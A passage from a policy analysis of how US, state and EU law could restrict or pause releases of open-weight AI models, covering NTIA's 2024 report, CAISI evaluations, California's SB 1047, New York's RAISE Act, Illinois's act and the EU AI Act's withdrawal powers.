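NTIA suggested that existing export law or a new act of Congress might provide the power to restrict open weights, but did not examine the legal question in detail. It also listed measures that don't restrict the weights, such as controls on dangerous materials, better filters against phishing and stronger defences for systems attackers might target.

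An appendix works through the risk that a model helps a lone person build a weapon. Officials would track how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the model could guide someone with a specialised master's degree, and suppliers sold the materials without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the model could guide only someone with a doctorate, the government would consider restricting the materials alone. If it could guide an average adult even though the law already tightly controlled the materials, restricting the models would be the only option left. NTIA meant these thresholds to illustrate the process and did not propose them as policy.

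### What a triggered pause could use

NTIA's cycle has most of the parts of a triggered pause, including indicators, thresholds set in advance and prepared responses, but it lacks an automatic consequence. When an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would only have to consider acting, and NTIA gave no agency the power to act. It also set no numerical threshold. Officials would have to judge whether risks "substantially outweigh" benefits, and reasonable officials could argue about that for longer than the time available to act.

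The report could still matter in court. In the example of the 90-day order, the government's weak point was that the finding of danger concerned Lab A's model, not Lab B's. After a public consultation, NTIA concluded that the capabilities of closed models are good indicators of what open-weight models may later do. A government lawyer could cite this to argue that Lab A's result justified a brief delay for Lab B. Lab B's lawyer would answer that NTIA treated the indicator as a reason to monitor, and thought restrictions on access should require significant evidence of risk.

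NTIA offered much less on fine-tuners. It accepted that they are hard to monitor and that people can still share weights after hosting sites remove them. The French company Mistral had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA noted that a model's size and use affect how well takedown requests work, since the largest and most popular models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. But the only fine-tuning measure in its worked example was for closed models, whose developers would control what data customers could use. For weights already in private hands, it could offer only measures further downstream.

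### What became of the monitoring

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. NTIA's report was only advice, so it contained no rules to repeal. But the revocation ended the order's requirement that developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. That requirement was the closest the government had come to making evidence-gathering compulsory.

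In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) moved policy towards promoting open models, arguing that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan said the decision whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). A triggered pause would contradict that principle, but the plan is a statement of policy and would not stop Congress from enacting a pause.

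Some monitoring continued under the US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models. In 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the Action Plan and presented the work as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. His main point was that America was winning, but the tests can also help answer NTIA's question of whether open weights are dangerous.

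By the spring of 2026, CAISI was measuring something very close to NTIA's runway, although it compared Chinese models with American ones instead of open models with closed ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and analysed the results with a method from exam statistics. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is:

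p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task where GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of success, DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a 7% chance. The closest match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

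DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. CAISI found a longer one partly because it used private tests, which developers are less likely to have trained on. If a pause law relied on developers' own figures, regulators could misjudge how much time they had.

CAISI's later evaluations came out quickly and paid more attention to misuse. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. It found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. The government could test Kimi K3 before its weights were published because the Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered the model through its own service. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline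 for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 did not build an attack that could run any code the attacker chose on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. But it completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts.

The government can test an open-weight model before release if the developer offers a hosted version first. However, CAISI's assessments compare models with one another, not with a threshold for action. NTIA's standard for acting would require weighing benefits, which these assessments do not do. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), the framework might extend to open-weight models.

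### Whether the runway has become shorter

By July 2026, AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber capabilities had fallen to four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used different tests and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of software tasks models can complete.

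These figures do not go back far enough to show what has happened since NTIA's report. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses one general index for releases from 2024 to 2026. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
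|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier was already short when NTIA published its report, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier. The lag has since risen and fallen with no clear trend. It also varies by developer. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, trailed the closed frontier by almost three times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro had at release. An order that bound only American developers would therefore not cover the more capable open-weight models.

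The larger change is in what open-weight models can do. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, helped people with weapons of mass destruction more than the internet already did, and its evidence on cyberattacks was thin. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, which left the defenders a head start of about five months.

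A triggered pause might have slightly more time than these figures indicate because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a given score with private models before any public model does. If the trigger were a finding from internal tests, the pause would start earlier, provided that the laboratory reported the finding promptly.

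## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of dangerous models and made the original developer responsible for many modified copies. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models, but all three restrict releases less than SB 1047 would have.

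### What the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing at market prices to train. A staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation. The bill would therefore not have covered the weights already published.

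From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's FLOP threshold, but only the legislature could have changed its $100 million cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, developers could have trained larger models without being covered. If prices halved, for example, a model trained with nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than $100 million.

The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight also counted if they did as much damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which resembles part of NTIA's test of marginal risk. It also excluded harm that the developer's creation, storage,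 use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

### How the text changed

Early text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have had developers assess a model before training it. A developer that could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability would have escaped most of the later duties. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A legislative committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety plan and test the model.

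Four other provisions decided what the bill would do to open-weight models, and legislators rewrote all of them over the summer.

| Provision | Early June | Committee version, 18 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | Above 25% of the computation used to train the original | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if it costs more than $10 million |
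| What a developer must be able to shut down | Copies on its own or a computing cluster's machines, except those under standard licences | Training, the covered model, and derivatives it controls | Training, and covered models and derivatives it controls |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Release at an unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Banned if the model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Banned if it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |

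SB 1047 would have left the original developer partly responsible for "covered model derivatives." These included unmodified copies of the model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the bill's threshold. The developer would have had to consider all of them when testing the model and deciding whether to release it.

For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the 25% threshold and the fixed threshold were nearly the same. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the fixed threshold was 3% of the original computation, so fine-tuners of larger models would have taken over responsibility sooner than under the 25% rule. The fixed threshold was also easier to apply, because a fine-tuner knows how much computation it has used but may not know the original total. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the 25% rule had needed an extra clause to make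 developers disclose that total. European guidance later used a proportion again, setting it at one third.

The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" helped developers because it shifted the standard from the result to their conduct. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company that had tested its model thoroughly against malicious fine-tuning would have had a decent defence if a third party later misused it.

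Under a separate duty, the developer could not publish the weights if an unreasonable risk remained after careful testing. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the July version did not mention private use, which left it unclear whether a company could keep using a dangerous model internally. The final text barred the developer from using such a model for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

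### Fine-tuning below and above the line

Suppose Company A publishes a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Training took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP by the rule of thumb given earlier. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, Company A spent $150 million. The model is covered, and Company A is its developer.

Company B downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on 1 billion tokens of security reports. This takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP and costs about $3,000. Someone then uses B's version to attack a power grid and does $600 million of damage.

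B would have no duties under SB 1047 because it is not a developer. The attorney general could sue A, but would have to show that A had broken one of its duties, for example by not testing how easily fine-tuning removed the safeguards. A's release must also have caused or materially enabled the attack. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of A's computing cost, or $15 million, and a court could also award damages. If A had met all its duties, nobody would be liable under the bill, although B and the attacker could still face ordinary criminal charges or negligence claims.

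The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, a condition that Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated in its summary of the bill. Under a literal reading, B's $3,000 version was not a derivative because it cost too little, and the change was too small to make it a new covered model. This gap was probably a drafting mistake, since the derivative rule was supposed to keep the original developer responsible for small modifications. A would have struggled to exploit it because its safety plan had to address fine-tuning of any size.

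Now suppose B trains the model on 10 trillion more tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP and costs $30 million. B's version is a separate covered model, and B is its developer. B has to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies it controls, test the model, and keep it private if the risk is unreasonable. If someone attacks the power grid with it, B is liable on the same terms as A was in the first case. A still has some legal exposure, because its own plan had to consider whether others could use its model to create another dangerous one.

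B would have needed 10,000 times as much data to take over responsibility, and very few fine-tuners would train at that scale. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop B in the second case but not in the first, where B had broken no duty. SB 1047 would have affected small fine-tuners mainly by preventing the release of dangerous weights.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was renting. B's $30 million job would probably have triggered these requirements, but its $3,000 job would not have.

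### How the release ban would have worked in a pause

Under SB 1047, each developer would have assessed its own model and would not have needed a licence. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction if the developer got the assessment wrong.

In the earlier example of Lab A and Lab B, the attorney general could have sued Lab B to block its release and used Lab A's result as evidence of an unreasonable risk. But the state would have had to prove its case against each company separately and show that the capability could lead to harm on the scale the bill required. Both labs could have kept training in the meantime.

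The state might not have heard about Lab A's result in time either. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a worrying test score would not necessarily have counted as one. These limits would have made the bill a slow substitute for a triggered pause. The bill had one constitutional advantage over an agency order, because a judge would have decided whether to block the release, as *Freedman* requires for a prior restraint.

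### Can a developer answer for strangers' changes?

CalChamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm. It said a developer could not foresee every use of a published model, let alone block it, and that the threat of liability would discourage companies from publishing weights. It also objected that nobody could build a shutdown switch into a model that other people run on their own machines.

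The committee's staff supported the bill but partly shared the first worry. They noted OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, which the staff treated with some caution, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The bill would require the original developer to guarantee a covered model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computation, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

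Their remedy was to let a state agency change the FLOP threshold starting in 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The $10 million condition that legislators added in August largely defeated that remedy. However low the agency set the threshold, a fine-tuner who spent less than $10 million could not become responsible without a new law. This protected small companies, but it left the original developer as the only party with duties for nearly all modified versions.

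Supporters had a better answer on shutdown. The committee's amendments limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controls, and the August text applied the same limit to the covered model itself. The staff told open-source developers that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". They also said that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million and banned release only in extreme cases. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, added that a developer could be fined only if its violation led to critical harm, and otherwise faced only a court order. But the final text also allowed penalties for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

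None of the amendments could stop fine-tuners from stripping the safeguards from published weights. A developer who knew that its model could help someone cause mass casualties could hardly argue that those safeguards made publication safe, so reasonable care would usually mean keeping the weights private. CalChamber was therefore right that the bill would prevent some open releases, but the bill's purpose was to prevent the most dangerous ones. How many open releases it would have prevented depended on how many future models were that dangerous, and in 2024 nobody had good evidence on that.

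### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not mention open weights or fine-tuning.

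The objection about size is a good one, and NTIA had made much the same point two months earlier, but it is a better reason to add dangerous small models to the bill than to exempt large ones. Newsom's point about settings is hard to apply to open weights. A company can keep a model it runs itself out of hospitals or power stations, but it can't control where people use weights it has published. Regulators would have to supervise each user, which is much harder for a widely downloaded model than supervising one developer.

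Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for guardrails. CalChamber (2024) thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

### New York's release ban, passed and then removed

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. According to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but does not ban dangerous releases.

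New York's legislature initially went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction. Deployment included making a model available for modification or copying, so the ban covered publishing weights.

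The RAISE Act was more lenient than SB 1047 toward developers when someone else inflicted the harm. Such harm would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer who published weights could have argued that misuse was possible but not probable.

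The act had no rule about fine-tuners. It did count a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. But only developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models had any duties, so a newcomer who distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had none.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law, removing the release ban and the distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely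 with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### What the three laws do about open weights

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress first passes one of the proposals to override state AI laws.

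The New York and Illinois acts treat publishing weights as one way of deploying a model. A developer must post a short transparency report by the time it publishes the weights, and a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of its risk assessments. Open-weight developers have the same duties as other developers. New York's act requires large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, but it does not require them to control what happens to weights after they are published.

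Incident reporting rules work poorly for open-weight models. One kind of reportable incident is an unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If the developer's licence lets anyone modify the model, malicious fine-tuning may not count as unauthorised. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe, but it would already be public knowledge by then.

All three laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and count later fine-tuning toward it, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains for California. New York's definition of a frontier developer requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computation. This suggests that someone who fine-tunes a large open-weight model isn't covered just because the original training passed the threshold. On that reading, Company B would have no duties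 even after spending $30 million on fine-tuning, although SB 1047 would have made it a developer.

Illinois's looser definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so a court might count the original training. Even then, unless B's revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have to do little more than publish the short report and report incidents. Neither reading would give the state a way to stop B from fine-tuning.

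### Whether a state can stop a release now

None of the three laws lets officials block a release because a model is dangerous. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not let the state reject it over a model's risks. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a company with $500 million in revenue could ignore the rule for a year and pay $365,000, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

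New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could require more detailed reports, but a rule banning dangerous releases would be open to challenge because the legislature removed that ban from the act.

A company could, however, bind itself through its safety framework. New York will require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and Illinois will do the same from 2028, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company's framework promised to withhold the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability, or to stop releases when a rival reported a dangerous finding, breaking that promise would be illegal. If the laboratories negotiated the pacing agreement that the state sponsors asked for in September 2026, they could give it some legal force by writing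 it into their frameworks.

A company's promise in its framework not to publish weights would have modest legal force. The company may change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If it broke the promise, the state could fine it, but people would already have copies of the weights.

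## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and its power to withdraw models, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the three American state laws, the EU AI Act lets officials tell a developer to take a model off the market because of its risks. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing them, which it does through its AI Office.

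The rules apply to a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the articles on systemic-risk models, evaluations, withdrawal or fines.

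### What open-source release excuses

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions for open-source releases. Article 2(12) sounds the broadest. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules for products such as chatbots. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". It covers AI systems, which are working products built around a model, so it does not help a company that publishes only weights. The exemption in Article 25(4), for suppliers of software components, also excludes general-purpose models.

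Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from three duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model, meaning a general-purpose model with the most advanced capabilities.

| Provider's duty | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
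| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

The exemption therefore saves a developer some paperwork, but does not give it a right to publish a dangerous model.

A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but can keep the training data private. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use is too restrictive, so some models that anyone can download do not qualify.

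The provider also can't make money from the model. Under Recital 103, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, that includes charging for technical support or for a platform related to the model, but not posting the model on an open repository.

### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

Under Article 51, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

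The presumption misses some strong open-weight models. The 100-billion-parameter example in the first section falls just below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission would have to examine such a model's capabilities or designate it to bring it under the stricter rules. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

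Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If a company decides to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP and starts a 90-day training run the same day, it knows at once that the model will pass the threshold. It should therefore notify the Commission by day 14, at least 76 days before training ends, which would be valuable warning in a pause. But the provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish the weights, and it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

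The provider may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

### What the stricter duties mean for open weights

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including against deliberate misuse, and to assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from theft or misuse. None of these duties has an exception for open weights, but some are hard to carry out after the weights are published. A provider cannot add a filter to other people's copies, and it may never hear of an incident involving one. Providers therefore have to do most of their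 risk reduction before release.

The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't must show that they comply in some other way. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and three of its provisions matter for open weights:

- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model.
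- A company may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If it does not, its options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
- Security measures for the weights can stop once the company publishes them. They are also unnecessary for a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

The first two provisions should prevent the most dangerous releases by companies that follow the Code. As under SB 1047's reasonable care standard, a company could hardly justify publishing a model by pointing to safeguards that fine-tuners can remove. But the company judges the risks itself, and the Commission reviews that judgement only afterwards.

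The exception for less capable models resembles NTIA's comparison with weights that people can already download. Guarding a weaker model achieves little if attackers can download a stronger one, so each open release can reduce the security that the Code requires for other models. This could weaken a pause, because a company might stop protecting unpublished weights that fine-tuners could later improve.

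### When a release counts as placing a model on the market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This includes free supply, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and downloads, according to its *General FAQ*. A Chinese or American company that posts free weights to attract customers is therefore covered if it makes them available in the EU, but a student who posts a model as a hobby probably isn't. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

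A developer could try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The Commission could act against that company, but the company does not control the weights the developer posted.

The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models at that stage.

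The Act is less clear about internal use. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are excepted, but not those of systemic-risk models. A laboratory whose staff use an unreleased frontier model for everyday programming might therefore already have duties under the Act.

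### How the Commission can act against a model

The Commission has several powers, which need different findings. It does not have to use them all or take them in order.

| Power | What must come first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as systemic-risk | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to check whether the provider complies | The Commission sets a deadline for the reply |
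| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a need to investigate a systemic-risk model | The Commission sets a deadline for access |
| Request to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | Usually at least 10 working days for the provider to respond beforehand |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | A judgement that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Usually at least 10 working days for the provider to respond beforehand |
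| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or failure to comply with one of the requests above | At least 21 days for the provider to answer the Commission's findings |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under Article 90, the Commission may use its powers after the panel issues an alert, but it is not obliged to. It must first inform the Board, a body of member state representatives.

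Article 91 has the lowest threshold, because the Commission can ask for information without evidence of danger. For an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the Board. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the AI Office demand as much access as the provider's employees have, including to the weights, and make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. With an open-weight model, the AI Office could download the weights itself, although it might still need the provider's records to learn how the company assessed the risks.

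Article 93 requires an evaluation that raises concern before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, but it does not repeat that condition for withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it requires less evidence for the harsher measure. The Commission could argue that this lets it act quickly in an emergency. A provider would reply that lawmakers can't have intended this, and that withdrawing a model without evaluating it is neither necessary nor appropriate. The EU's courts would also ask whether the measure was proportionate.

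Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety enforcement. That law normally gives a provider at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except when the risk is urgent. Suppose the AI Office gave a provider 14 days to answer questions, then tested the model in 22 days, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If the provider then had two weeks to respond to the planned measure, the Commission could request a withdrawal after about 50 days. This estimate is optimistic, because the provider could ask for more time and the AI Office would need to consult the Board.

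The Implementing Regulation offers a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act, so an order might take days. But the Act's articles on these powers don't mention interim orders, so a provider could argue that the Commission exceeded its authority by giving itself this power through procedural rules. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models.

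Under Article 101, a company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could be fined more than its annual turnover. Collecting the fine from a company with no assets in the EU would be difficult. Providers based outside the EU must name a representative there before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, but a company willing to ignore a withdrawal request might ignore that duty too.

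### Whether one company's finding can justify orders against others

Suppose Lab A and Lab B from the earlier example both offer models in the EU, and Lab B is about to post the weights of a comparable model when Lab A reports its finding.

The Commission could send Lab B questions the next day. It can question many companies at once: *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that the AI Office's first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The scientific panel could also issue an alert about Lab B's model, since a dangerous result from a similar model might well be a reason to suspect a concrete risk.

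Stopping Lab B's release would be harder. An interim order requires evidence that Lab B itself has broken the Act, and a finding about Lab A's model is not such evidence. The finding could still help the Commission indirectly, because Article 55 requires Lab B to assess the risks of its own model, and an assessment that ignored Lab A's result might be inadequate. If Lab B refused to run the same test, the Commission would have a plausible case for an urgent order. If Lab B ran the test properly and found no dangerous capability, the Commission would have little case left.

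A finding by one company could therefore lead others to test again, but it could not automatically stop them all. To stop ten comparable developers, the Commission would need ten decisions, each with its own reasons and open to challenge in court. A challenge would not automatically suspend a decision, which helps the Commission when time is short.

If Lab B had never put its model on the market, it could also argue that the Act does not yet cover the model and so has not been infringed. The Commission would point to the duty to give notice of a model before training ends, and to Article 55's requirement to address risks that come from a model's development. The interim power would also have little purpose if the Commission could use it only after release. Whether the Act applies before release is still unsettled, and this is the most important question for open weights because an order made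 after release comes too late.

Under Article 93, the provider of a systemic-risk model can also use talks with the AI Office to offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can then make binding. If the main laboratories each promised not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability, the Commission could turn their promises into something close to a common pause. However, a developer that refused to make this promise could continue publishing them.

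### Recalling a model that people have already copied

Suppose a French company posts a systemic-risk model's weights in early November 2026. A month later, hosting sites hold 200 exact copies and 100 fine-tuned versions, and an unknown number of people have saved the weights privately. The AI Office then finds that the model can help attack electricity networks, and the Commission requests a recall.

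It is unclear exactly what the company would have to do, because Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, not models. Recall covers measures to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is already in the supply chain from reaching the market. Applied to models, withdrawal would stop new supply and recall would deal with the copies that people already have.

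The company could delete its own download page, shut down its hosted version and stop issuing updates. It could also warn its business customers and ask them to delete their copies. These steps would keep the model from some people who had planned to try it, and large companies would probably stop using it to avoid legal trouble. Fine-tuners who had not yet downloaded the weights would have to look for them elsewhere.

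The company could also ask hosting sites to remove the 300 other copies. Many sites might agree, but the Commission could not compel them under Article 93, which applies only to providers. The Act's duties on distributors would not cover a site that hosts only weights, because the Act defines a distributor as someone who supplies AI systems. Even if the sites removed 290 copies, anyone could repost the model from the remaining ten or from a private copy.

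The people who made the 100 fine-tuned versions would not have to comply either. A fine-tuner usually becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and probably none of them used nearly that much. The recall would therefore leave the modified versions online, including any whose makers had removed the safeguards.

The Commission could fine the company for refusing to take down its own copy, but hardly for failing to retrieve copies it does not control. It might also fine the company for inadequate testing before release.

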